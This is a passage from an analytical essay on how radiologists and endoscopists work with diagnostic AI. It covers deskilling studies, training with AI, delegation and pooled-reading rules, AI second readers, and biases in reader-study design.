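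It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. Sánchez seems right to classify the evidence for lost skill as a "signal", which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

### When the AI goes away for longer

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

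| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect, because the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. This also fits an explanation based on effort. A doctor who still uses AI on some days may keep expecting its marks on the others, while one who no longer has it must get used to searching without it.

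The Norwegian study doesn't rule out deskilling, though. Its results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group also had about 17 months to improve between the first and last phases, so a flat result could mean they learned less than they would have without AI.

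*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a longer Japanese study that covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Its results were more encouraging for endoscopists who already had high detection rates. They kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Nobody knows how much either group would have improved if the hospital had never introduced AI.

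### Lung nodules on CT

The closest evidence from radiology comes from CT scans. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who had used AI to find lung nodules for about 26 months and then stopped. The radiologists reread 980 chest CT scans that they had reported before they ever used the AI. They did this first without AI, and then again after three months of working without it.

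| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| Reread after stopping AI | 260 (26.5%) |
| Reread after three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

The radiologists' skill seems to have faded and then come back with practice, but some of the first drop could have had nothing to do with AI. The original reports came from ordinary clinical work, whereas the radiologists did the rereadings from the images alone. They may have searched less carefully because no patient was waiting, or done worse without clinical information.

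The rise from 26.5% to 43.2% is more informative, because the radiologists did both rereadings from the images alone. But they had seen the same scans a few months earlier and may have guessed what the study was about. They also reported nodules on more scans than they had originally. If they had only regained a lost skill, we would expect them to return to about 38%, so they had probably also started searching harder or reporting more doubtful spots.

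The differences mainly involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less. There was no reference standard, so nobody knows whether the 163 additional scans in the last reading contained nodules. A radiologist who mistook small blood vessels for nodules would also have a higher detection rate. A comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI and reread their own scans on the same schedule would have shown how much of the change came from rereading.

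Wu and colleagues warn of a "vulnerability window" when the AI is down or a department changes its workflow. Their results justify some concern but can't show whether the radiologists lost skill or put in less effort. If the drop was real, it seems to have been reversible within three months.

### The evidence on chest films

No published study appears to have tested whether experienced radiologists read chest X-rays worse after months or years of working with AI. The closest experiments each involved only eight residents, who are doctors training as radiologists.

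In one experiment, the residents read 150 chest films unaided, and the researchers then divided them into two groups of similar ability. One group read 200 films with AI as a second reader, while the other read the same films without it. Sensitivity was 53% with AI and 43% without. Both groups then read another 150 films unaided, and the advantage disappeared. Sensitivity was 44% for the residents who had used AI and 46% for the others. Specificity was 90% in both groups.

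Using the AI therefore taught the residents little and did not noticeably harm their reading skill. But 200 films are far too few to show the effects of years of reliance, and residents who detect fewer than half of the abnormalities have limited skill to lose.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight residents in Brescia to score how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on 150 chest films. The residents scored 50 films without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available on request, and 50 with the AI's scores always displayed. They requested the scores for 70% of the films where they had the choice. Their errors fell with AI, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement could come from following the same software.

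Despite the paper's title, the experiment by Savardi and colleagues can't show deskilling, because the residents never read films unaided after a period of using AI. It instead tested how residents coped with the AI's errors. When the AI's score was wrong by more than 3 points out of 18, the residents' scores were off by just under 3 points on average. They did not fully follow the AI, which is reassuring evidence of resistance to automation bias but doesn't show whether a skill lasts.

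### Radiologists who train with AI

Bainbridge worried that later operators would lack their predecessors' skills, and the same concern applies to radiology. Most participants in studies of experienced radiologists learned to read X-rays without AI. If future radiologists learn less, today's results will overstate how well that generation will work with the software.

Trainees could learn less because they no longer have to find things for themselves. A trainee who sees a box around a nodule may learn what that nodule looks like, but gets no practice in searching a lung for one. Bainbridge also pointed out that the supervisors operators call for help lose skill without practice. In a hospital, the equivalent supervisor is the senior radiologist who checks a trainee's readings, so training could also get worse if senior radiologists lose skill.

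AI could instead help trainees learn by giving them more feedback than a busy senior colleague can. Savardi and colleagues describe it as a tutor available around the clock, and the residents in their study consulted it mainly for feedback. The residents also preferred to form their own view before seeing the AI's scores.

Several experiments support this more hopeful view. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with AI scored 52 out of 100 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In a larger trial over 18 months, residents who trained with AI became better at diagnosing thyroid nodules than those who trained conventionally. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy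 training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did better when they later worked independently, but the study included only six endoscopists and was not randomised.

Training with AI has had mixed results for reading X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one group of medical students who became better at finding hip fractures and another who gained no significant advantage on chest X-rays. The first group practised on 100 cases and the second on only 15. According to the review, the chest software was also less accurate because it had to detect several findings, while the hip software made a single yes-or-no classification.

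AI therefore seems able to teach when someone builds a course around it, especially for a narrow task. The eight residents who learned nothing measurable instead did something closer to using AI while working through a hospital's films. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of mammography residents, makes a plausible distinction between passively accepting the AI's output, which may encourage overreliance, and comparing it with one's own reading, which may help people learn.

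Trainees who read each X-ray before seeing the AI's output would practice searching and could then compare their reading with the AI's. But if the AI misses one nodule in ten and trainees get no other feedback, they will learn to ignore the kind of nodule it misses. A department most needs radiologists for those nodules, so trainees also need cases with an independent answer, such as a later CT scan.

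### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge wanted operators to take manual control for a short period in each shift, or to have simulator practice where that was impractical. The equivalents in radiology would be regular sessions without AI and a library of old films with known answers. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation.

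The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided sessions are enough to preserve skill. Its endoscopists had the AI off for almost half of their colonoscopies, much more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the drop came from a change in patients, it has no bearing on whether unaided sessions work. If it came from lower effort, extra unaided work may not help unless something else, such as finding out what they missed, makes people search more carefully.

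Turning the AI off also deprives patients of its help. Radiologists can avoid this by reading the film unaided and then checking the AI's output before they sign the report. The patient still gets both readings, but the department loses the time the AI would have saved on those films.

Unaided sessions provide little practice with rare findings. If a radiologist reads 50 films in a weekly session and 5% are abnormal, they would see only two or three abnormal films a week. A finding present on one film in 200 would come up about once a month, and the radiologist might never learn whether they had read it correctly.

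A case library can supply many more examples, with immediate feedback. Bainbridge noted that operators can learn a plant's basic behaviour on a primitive simulator but need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Radiologists have an advantage here, because an old chest film looks the same in a library as it did at work. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trainees performed about as well on simulated brain MRI cases as on real ones.

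The library could include films that the hospital's own software has misread, like the 31 significant misses in the British trial, so that radiologists practise on the errors they most need to catch. However, Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The next version of the software may fail in new ways, so radiologists could practise searching the whole image instead of memorising what the current version usually misses.

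Radiologists in a library session also know that they are being tested, so they may read better than they do on a busy afternoon. A good score therefore can't rule out a lack of effort in their daily work.

Neither remedy seems to have been properly tested on chest films. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Reading a share of the films before seeing the AI's result and adding a case library still seems sensible, since both take little effort compared with the harm of losing the skill and finding out only when the department needs it.

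### When a lost skill matters

Some skills are not worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that people practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent or wrong. The comparison with calculators somewhat overstates how reliable AI readers are, because accountants rarely need to check a calculator for errors.

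Radiologists need unaided skill when the software is down, but they may need it even if the software never fails, because a well-designed system rejects films that are blurry or outside its range. Those films are likely to be harder than average, and the radiologist has to read them without help. This is close to Bainbridge's point that an operator who takes over needs more skill than usual.

The skill also matters when the AI is working, because a radiologist needs it to decide when to overrule the AI. In an earlier invented example, the radiologist accepted 87 of the software's 90 correct marks and found 4 of the 10 unmarked findings, for a total of 91. If the radiologist's skill fades and they catch only one of the unmarked findings, the total falls to 88, two fewer than the AI finds alone. The department would notice the lost skill at once during an outage, but might miss it here because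 the radiologist still appears to be doing well.

A radiologist who responded by accepting every mark would recover all 90 findings the AI had marked, but would also accept all of its false alarms. Dismissing a false alarm where a rib crosses a vessel takes skill too, and a radiologist who can't do it will send more healthy people for CT scans.

Losing a reading skill matters less as the AI gets better, at least on the films it reads. In the 1,000-film example, the radiologist was right and the improved AI wrong on only ten films, so even a perfect memory for normal anatomy could add little. If radiologists had been overruling such an AI too often, losing confidence in their own readings might even make the final decisions more accurate.

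However, a department needs some people who can read films without AI to judge how accurate its AI is. If the expert panel that sets the reference standard depends on the same software, its members may overlook what the software overlooks, and the AI will appear more accurate than it is. Even a hospital that rarely wants its radiologists to overrule the AI therefore has a reason to have some of them keep practicing without it.

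## Splitting or pooling the readings instead

A department that keeps radiologists who can read without AI has alternatives to making them check the AI's readings. It could send some films to the AI and others to radiologists, combine separate readings of the same film by a fixed rule, or have the software look for misses after the radiologist has finished. Each option avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described but has its own drawbacks.

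### Deciding who reads each film

Delegation is a rule that sends each film to the radiologist alone, to the AI alone, or to the radiologist with the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their experiment to work out the best such rule. The AI processes every film first, since running it costs almost nothing. The rule then looks at the AI's score and picks the option with the lowest total cost:

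total cost = m × (expected errors) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

Here m is the harm from one missed finding, in dollars. A false alarm counts as half a miss, because the radiologists' treatment recommendations implied roughly that ratio. With or without the AI, a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, about what Agarwal and colleagues paid.

A radiologist is therefore worth consulting only if they prevent more than 10/m errors per film. If a miss costs $100, they have to prevent one error in every ten films, which is hard when the AI is fairly accurate. If a miss costs $10,000, one error in every thousand films is enough. Nobody knows the right value of m, so Agarwal and colleagues solved the problem for a wide range of values, focusing on airspace opacity.

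When a miss costs less than $100, the AI decides almost every case. Radiologists get more cases as the cost rises, but their share levels off at 51%. The AI keeps the rest even when radiologists' time hardly matters, because when its score is low, it is more accurate than radiologists who have its help. Radiologists are better when the AI is unsure, and they read most of their cases without seeing its output. The most accurate version of the rule makes fewer errors than having radiologists read everything unaided, and it saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

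The rule withholds the AI's output only because radiologists did not combine it correctly with their own readings. If they had, every case would go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist with the AI, and the radiologists' share would grow quickly once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision.

In practice, a radiologist who reads a film looks for everything, but the analysis covers one finding at a time. Suppose the AI can decide each finding without a radiologist on 49% of films, and that which films these are is unrelated from one finding to the next. With two findings, only 24% of films would need no radiologist, and with five, only 3%. The real figures would be higher, because a film clear of one problem is often clear of others. But the saving of $4.90 still assumes that the doctor who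 ordered the film has only one question, the situation Agarwal and colleagues say their method suits best.

Radiologists might also read differently under such a rule. In the experiment they saw a mix of easy and hard films. If they knew a film had reached them because the AI was unsure, they might search harder or become quicker to report disease. Agarwal and colleagues leave this question to later work.

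### A reanalysis of the same experiment

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, reanalysed part of the data, and their results seem at first to contradict the claim that radiologists should rarely see the AI's output. They call people "impressionable" because their answers depend on how the AI's output is presented, so a delegation rule has to choose what to show as well as whom to ask. They trained a small neural network to predict how well each option would do on a given film from the image, the AI's score and the finding being checked for. A hospital can enter its current cost of radiologist time and get a new allocation without retraining the network, which could help if radiologists are scarcer at night.

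The test covered two findings on each of 65 films, or 130 readings. The cost of consulting a radiologist is measured in the same units as accuracy, so a cost of 0.02 means the radiologist has to bring the stated probability at least two percentage points closer to the experts' answer.

| Cost of consulting a radiologist | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 43 | 69 |
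| 0.02 | 94 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 130 | 0 | 0 |

When radiologists' time was treated as free, the allocation sent 69 readings, more than half, to a radiologist with AI. But 47 of those concerned abnormalities of the heart and mediastinum, where the allocation scored 0.768 out of 1, the same as the AI alone on those films. Consulting radiologists on 51 of the 65 films made no measurable difference to the score. Radiologists helped with airspace opacity, where the allocation scored 0.795 and the AI alone 0.697. The allocation sent 39 of those films to a radiologist alone and 22 to a radiologist with AI, which is much closer to what Agarwal and colleagues found.

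The reanalysis therefore gives some reason to doubt the word "rarely", but it doesn't show that radiologists with AI are the best readers for most films. It is also small, and it left out the readings made with clinical history, which is the main thing a radiologist knows that this AI does not. Radiologists would probably have earned a larger share if those readings had been included.

The clearest result is that the share of readings involving a radiologist falls quickly as radiologists' time becomes more expensive. A cost of 0.02 cuts that share from 86% to 28%. Two hospitals with the same software and equally good radiologists could therefore reasonably divide the work very differently if radiologists' time costs more at one than at the other.

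### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with Agarwal, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argued for dividing the work in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models:

- In the AI-first model, the AI starts the work, for example by preparing the clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
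- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the film, and the AI then does things like writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the rest go to both.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising of these. *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, in Radiology Business, quotes the editorial's reason for separating roles: merging the work of the AI and the radiologist into a single process can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. A hospital could also switch between models. A trauma centre, for instance, might have the AI read chest films first overnight and residents read them first during teaching hours.

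The AI-first model avoids double counting when the AI reads the records and the radiologist reads the image, because the radiologist can't then mistake one shadow for two signs of disease. But the radiologist can't see what the AI's summary of the records has left out, just as they can't with a draft report. They still have a small supervisory job, and checking the records would use up the time the summary was meant to save.

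Checking is easier in the doctor-first model, because a radiologist who has already read the film only has to make sure that the report matches that reading.

Rajpurkar and Topol propose these models in their editorial but don't test them, and they ask for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. The experiment most directly supports case allocation, although it suggests that few cases should go to both the AI and a radiologist.

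### Clearing normal films automatically

Automatic clearing, which the Kaunas clinic already uses, is the simplest form of delegation. In the British trial, the software missed a clinically significant finding on 31 of the 12,422 films it marked normal.

At $10 a film, having radiologists read those 12,422 films would cost about $124,000, or $4,000 for each significant miss they caught. By the delegation formula, clearing the films automatically makes sense only if the average significant miss does less than about $4,000 of harm. A missed lung cancer surely does more than that. Some of the other misses may have done less, and radiologists also raise false alarms on normal films, which makes their reading somewhat less valuable. Using British pay would also change the $4,000 figure. Still, it is hard to justify clearing the films automatically on the savings alone.

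A department where films wait weeks for a reading could have a better reason to split the readings, because its radiologists might find more disease if they spent less time on clearly normal films and more on the others. The British software would spare them only about a fifth of the films, though, and those are probably among the quickest to read.

Splitting the readings can save radiologists more work in breast screening than with chest films. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only those the AI rated high-risk, their reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening detected. These figures come from a retrospective calculation, not a trial. The difference may arise because radiologists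 check a screening mammogram only for signs of cancer, whereas clearing a chest film means ruling out everything that might matter.

The AI can also decide some abnormal cases. In a study of 41,469 mammograms described in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the AI decided whether to recall a woman when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it was not. This rule depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. If it misses a cancer with high confidence, no radiologist sees the mammogram.

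ChestLink is certified in Europe to clear normal chest films on its own. American rules are stricter but allow some software to work alone. Mousa counts more than 700 radiology models with FDA clearance and notes that a few models may operate without a physician reading the image. One example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease.

### The hard remainder

Delegation deliberately leaves people with the hard parts of the job, as Bainbridge warned automation would. Radiologists get the films on which the AI is unsure and no longer see the plainly normal ones. A list of only doubtful films is likely to be more tiring, and each film probably takes longer than average, so $10 may be too low a price for reading them.

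If radiologists stop seeing ordinary normal films, their memory of normal anatomy could also fade, and they might start to see disease in harmless variants.

The first part of this objection has a good reply. Bainbridge complained about leftover tasks that nobody had planned for, but a sensible delegation rule gives radiologists the films on which they have measurably outperformed the AI. They read these films in full and unaided, which gives them practice in the skill the department needs and leaves them no machine decision to monitor. Disease is also more common among these films, so the prevalence effect should make radiologists miss less of it.

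The reply works less well for the normal films that radiologists no longer see. One remedy is to put a random sample of them back on the worklist, without telling radiologists which ones they are. This would help radiologists keep their sense of what is normal. Five per cent of the films cleared in the British trial would be about 620 a year, which would take only about ten hours to read at a minute each.

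However, the sample would be a poor way to detect that the software had got worse. At one significant miss in 400 films, it would contain one or two misses a year. If an update doubled the software's miss rate, the department would expect to find three, and it couldn't tell that from bad luck. It would learn more by running a fixed library of films with known disease through the software after every update, which takes almost no radiologist time. But the library would not reveal problems caused by a new X-ray machine or a change in patients, so a department that clears films automatically needs both the sample and the library.

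### Combining two readings by a fixed rule

Pooling means that the radiologist and the AI each read the film without seeing the other's answer, and a rule chosen in advance combines their answers. The radiologist can't be led into repeating the AI's errors, because they don't know what the AI found. The two readers' errors still aren't fully independent, since some films are hard for both.

The invented AI reader misses 10 of 100 findings, and the radiologist catches 7 of those 10 when reading unaided. We also assume the radiologist raises 45 false alarms on the 900 healthy films, 20 of them on films where the AI raises one too.

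| Rule | Findings caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87 | 45 |
| AI alone | 90 | 180 |
| Abnormal if either marks it | 97 | 205 |
| Abnormal only if both mark it | 80 | 20 |
| Another radiologist settles disagreements | 94 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the other radiologist correctly settles 14 of the 17 disagreements over real findings and 165 of the 185 over healthy films. That rule does better than either reader on both measures, but the other radiologist has to look at 202 films, a fifth of the total. For comparison, the radiologist who saw the AI's marks and searched the unmarked areas less carefully caught 91 findings.

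No rule recovers the three findings that both readers missed. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, suggests setting the AI's threshold to suit the human reader it is paired with. A very sensitive AI may be most useful alongside readers who seldom report disease.

When both readers give probabilities, a formula that combines them can do better than a vote, and it can allow for overlap between the two readings to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone has to fit the formula to past films for which both readings and the right answer are known, and refit it whenever the software changes.

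In the chest-film experiment, such a formula ranked films better than the AI did alone. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates imply that a perfect combination would have brought the radiologists' probabilities about 0.077 closer to the experts' answer, roughly a third of the error they made with the film alone. Some of the gain would probably come from correcting the radiologists' own inaccurate probabilities, which a formula could do without any AI.

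A mammography study suggests that a second reader can repeat the first reader's mistakes when no fixed rule combines their answers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either the AI or a radiologist read first, and a second radiologist made the final decision. Final accuracy was 85.0% when a radiologist read first but only 80.8% when the AI did, which was lower than the 84.5% that the first radiologists averaged alone. The AI raised far more false alarms than those radiologists, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with 84.5%. The second radiologists apparently accepted some of the AI's false alarms, because who read first should have made no difference if they had ignored the first reading.

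Bainbridge's argument applies least to pooling. Radiologists read every film, so they stay in practice. They don't watch a machine, and they don't have to judge whether a better reader has made a mistake, because the rule determines the final reading. However, the department saves no reading time.

A fixed rule also leaves out the radiologist's reasons. Suppose the AI labels surgical staples as haemorrhage, and the radiologist, who knows about the operation, gives haemorrhage a 5% chance. The formula gives that 5% the same weight as a 5% based on a vague impression, so the AI's reading may still prevail. To allow for this, the department could have radiologists note, before they see any output, anything on the film that the software is likely to misread. Letting them overrule the pooled answer afterwards would return them to supervising the AI.

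Radiologists might also exaggerate their confidence to sway the formula. One who is 80% sure of a nodule and expects the AI to disagree could enter 99% to make sure the combined result favors a nodule. Agarwal and colleagues raised this possibility but did not study it. The formula would need regular refitting to correct for the exaggeration, which might lead radiologists to exaggerate more.

### The AI as a second reader

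Topff and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial AI second reader on 25,104 chest films from two institutions, after radiologists had signed the reports. They confirmed clinically relevant misses on 0.1% of the films, or about 25. The misses were mainly lung nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidations (areas where something other than air fills the lung), according to the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*. The software didn't interrupt anyone's reading, but someone had to review many discrepancies to find those 25.

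This review is inefficient because misses are rare, and laboratory tests tend to hide the problem. In *Beyond the First Read*, Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) built a tool that compares the areas a radiologist marked with those a detection program finds abnormal. They simulated misses by deleting a radiologist's mark from about 30% of the abnormal films. The tool found 78% of the deleted findings, and 44% of its suggestions were correct.

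About one film in seven in that test had a simulated miss, compared with one in a thousand in the study by Topff and colleagues. If the tool raised false alarms equally often in a hospital, only about one suggestion in 190 would be right. A radiologist had also originally seen the deleted findings, so they were probably easier to find than real misses.

The largest project to look for overlooked cancers this way is in Central and Eastern Europe. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that software analysed 494,688 routine films from 41 hospitals between January 2025 and August 2026. Radiologists reviewed the images, an external panel re-examined those the AI had flagged, and 4,288 examinations were followed up. Doctors found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, about one for every 20 examinations followed up. It isn't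 clear that the software always ran after a signed report, so this may not have been second reading in the strict sense.

Earlier figures from the same presenter cover nine Czech hospitals in the first half of 2025 and show more of the work involved. The table uses numbers from the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*.

| Stage | Number | Per new cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Films analysed | 96,459 | 1,786 |
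| Films flagged by the AI | 16,030 | 297 |
| Films the panel found suspicious | 837 | 16 |
| Patients sent for immediate tests | 211 | 4 |
| New cancers found | 54 | 1 |

Testing four patients for each new cancer seems reasonable, especially as 70 of the 211 had a cancer that doctors already knew about. Most of the work fell to the panel, which had to review nearly 300 flagged films for each new cancer. Many of those films were presumably flagged correctly for something else, such as an enlarged heart, and the ratio may improve because 276 suspicious cases were still under evaluation.

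Neither set of results shows how many of these cancers would have been missed without the AI. There was no comparison group, and radiologists might have reported many of the 209 without its help. To find out, researchers would need the radiologist's original report on each film, or data from similar hospitals without the software.

The evidence on early detection is weak for a similar reason. Among patients with a first diagnosis of lung cancer, 44.1% were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3% of those whose cancer was already known or treated. But people with a known cancer often have X-rays because it has spread or come back, so they would tend to have later stages whatever the software did. More usefully, 45.5% of the newly diagnosed patients with available information were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the Czech screening programme's age range, so reading routine films again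 could reach people whom screening doesn't.

Judged by Bainbridge's argument, second reading works well for the radiologist who reports the film. They read it first and in full, stay in practice, and are alerted by the software only when its reading differs from theirs. They might become less careful if they know that something will catch their misses, but neither of these projects measured whether this happens.

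The people who review the software's flags are in a worse position. They go through a long series of them, and about one in 300 turns up an overlooked cancer. This is much like the watching for rare events that Bainbridge thought people do badly. The arrangement has moved the monitoring from the reporting radiologist to a panel. A department could reduce the load by flagging only suspected cancers that the signed report doesn't mention, but it would then miss other overlooked findings, such as a pneumothorax.

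If the hospital treats the radiologist's report as a draft and the AI's later reading as the correction, radiologists may start changing reports to avoid trouble, even correct ones. Recording how often reviewers reject an AI flag, and how often those rejections were correct, would give radiologists a better basis for standing by their reports.

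## How to measure complementarity fairly

A hospital choosing between these arrangements needs to know how accurate each one is, but a study's design can determine which appears more accurate. Some common design choices favour the radiologist with AI, some favour the AI alone, and others can favour either. The effects Bainbridge described are also hard to measure, because they take months to develop and concern rare errors.

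### The usual reader study

Most tests of AI readers use a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several radiologists read the same films with and without the AI. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies that make detection software, recommends this design. If every radiologist reads every film, the design is "fully crossed" and has the most statistical power for a given number of films.

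The result may be a fluke because the radiologists were unusually good or the films unusually easy. The analysis has to allow for both possibilities before the result can apply to other radiologists and patients. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of animal X-rays, describes the problem when an analysis doesn't do this. Eleven radiologists read many of the same 50 cases, which produced over 16,000 data points. The researchers treated these as independent, which probably made their results look more certain than they were.

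The order of the readings can also affect the result. In a sequential study, the radiologist reads a film unaided and then looks again with the AI's output. In a cross-over study, the two readings take place in separate sessions. The FDA wants these at least four weeks apart so that radiologists forget the films. Sequential studies can favour the combination of radiologist and AI, because radiologists who know that a second look is coming may leave doubtful findings for later. To discourage this, the FDA suggests having them read some films only unaided, and telling them which ones after they have recorded their answer.

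*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a sequential study with three experts and three residents in intensive care. The study used films taken with patients lying on their backs, which make a pneumothorax hard to see, and used CT scans as the reference standard.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
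| AI alone | 61.0% | 94.3% |
| Experts alone | 65.6% | 90.9% |
| Experts with AI | 68.0% | 95.6% |
| Residents alone | 46.8% | 96.7% |
| Residents with AI | 57.3% | 96.2% |

The experts with AI had higher sensitivity and specificity than either the experts or the AI alone, but a fair test of complementarity would compare them on the same cases. The AI's figures come from the full set of 454 half-chests, while each doctor read a different selection with a higher share of pneumothoraces. The experts' gain in sensitivity could also be due to chance, and some of their gain in specificity could come from looking at the images twice.

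### Who competes, and with what information

Nakamura and colleagues did test the AI alone. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a review of how the FDA assesses such software, reader studies typically have only two arms, with and without the AI. Companies also test the software alone, but separately. Leaving out the AI-alone arm favours the combination, because people may take the combination's improvement over the radiologist alone as proof that the radiologist is still needed. Including that arm would add almost no work, since the software has to process the films anyway.

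The information given to each side can bias the comparison in either direction. If radiologists see the patient's history and earlier films while the AI gets one image, the comparison favours the radiologists, and the combination may perform best only because of the extra information. Many reader studies instead show everyone only the image. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared commercial software with an emergency physician on 920 chest films. The physician, who saw no history or earlier films, was less accurate than the software on all eight findings. At work, the physician would have had some of that history, such as which patients had come in after a fall.

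Whether it is unfair to give radiologists more information than the software depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital deciding what to buy should test the software with the information it can use in practice. A test of whether radiologists' judgement adds anything should give both the same information. Otherwise, a combination that outperforms the software alone this year could fall behind once the software can read the patient's record.

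### Thresholds and the cost of errors

In the pneumothorax study, residents using the AI had lower sensitivity but higher specificity than the AI alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 half-chests have a pneumothorax. At the published rates, the AI alone would find about four more of them than the residents with AI, but raise about 17 more false alarms. The residents with AI therefore do better unless a miss is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

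Comparing readers at different thresholds can therefore favour either side. Researchers can correct for this by adjusting the AI's threshold until its specificity matches the radiologists' and then comparing sensitivities. This requires the AI's scores, which companies don't always reveal. Damar and Yaman couldn't try other thresholds because the software hid all scores of 50 or less. Researchers can also test the effect of the threshold itself. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read the same chest films with two versions of the software, one tuned for sensitivity and one for specificity, without knowing which was which.

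Plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so when disease is rare it favours whoever raises fewer false alarms. The choice of measure can even determine whether AI appears to help or harm radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that, with AI, radiologists' probabilities for two main findings were on average very slightly further from the experts' answer. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, turned the probabilities from the same experiment into yes-or-no answers for 15 findings, and the radiologists' accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

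### What counts as the right answer

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of research methods, found that most studies of AI in radiology used the radiology report as the right answer. This favours radiologists, because if the AI marks a real nodule that the reporting radiologist overlooked, the study counts the mark as a false alarm. An expert panel is better, but it misses some of the same findings, and it must not include the radiologists being tested. If the panel members have seen the AI's output, the bias favours the AI and any radiologist who follows it.

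A later CT scan avoids much of this, but only some patients get one. Agarwal and colleagues decided against relying on medical records partly because doctors order definitive tests selectively, depending on what the radiologist recommended. Suppose 100 patients have a nodule and the AI marks 80 of them. If doctors order a CT scan for 60 of the marked patients but only 5 of the unmarked ones, a study of patients with scans would put the AI's sensitivity at 92% (60 of 65), when it is actually 80%.

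Something like this may have happened in Damar and Yaman's study. The radiologists who reported the CT scans, which were the reference standard, never saw the AI's output, because the hospital showed it only in the emergency department. But the emergency doctors could see it, typically four minutes after the X-ray, and the CT scan typically followed more than an hour after the X-ray. If a mark from the software made them more likely to order a scan, the study would have included a larger share of the software's successes than of its misses.

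*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' reports with five image models on chest films from a public database. The reference standard was the results of two blood tests for heart trouble, NT-proBNP and troponin, which no image reader had influenced. Each model contained information about the blood results that the reports lacked, and vice versa. However, few findings on a chest film have a matching blood test.

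### Test conditions and hindsight

Researchers usually add films with disease, because a natural sample would contain very few. This tends to raise radiologists' sensitivity relative to the AI's, because radiologists miss less disease when it is more common (the prevalence effect), while the software's threshold stays the same.

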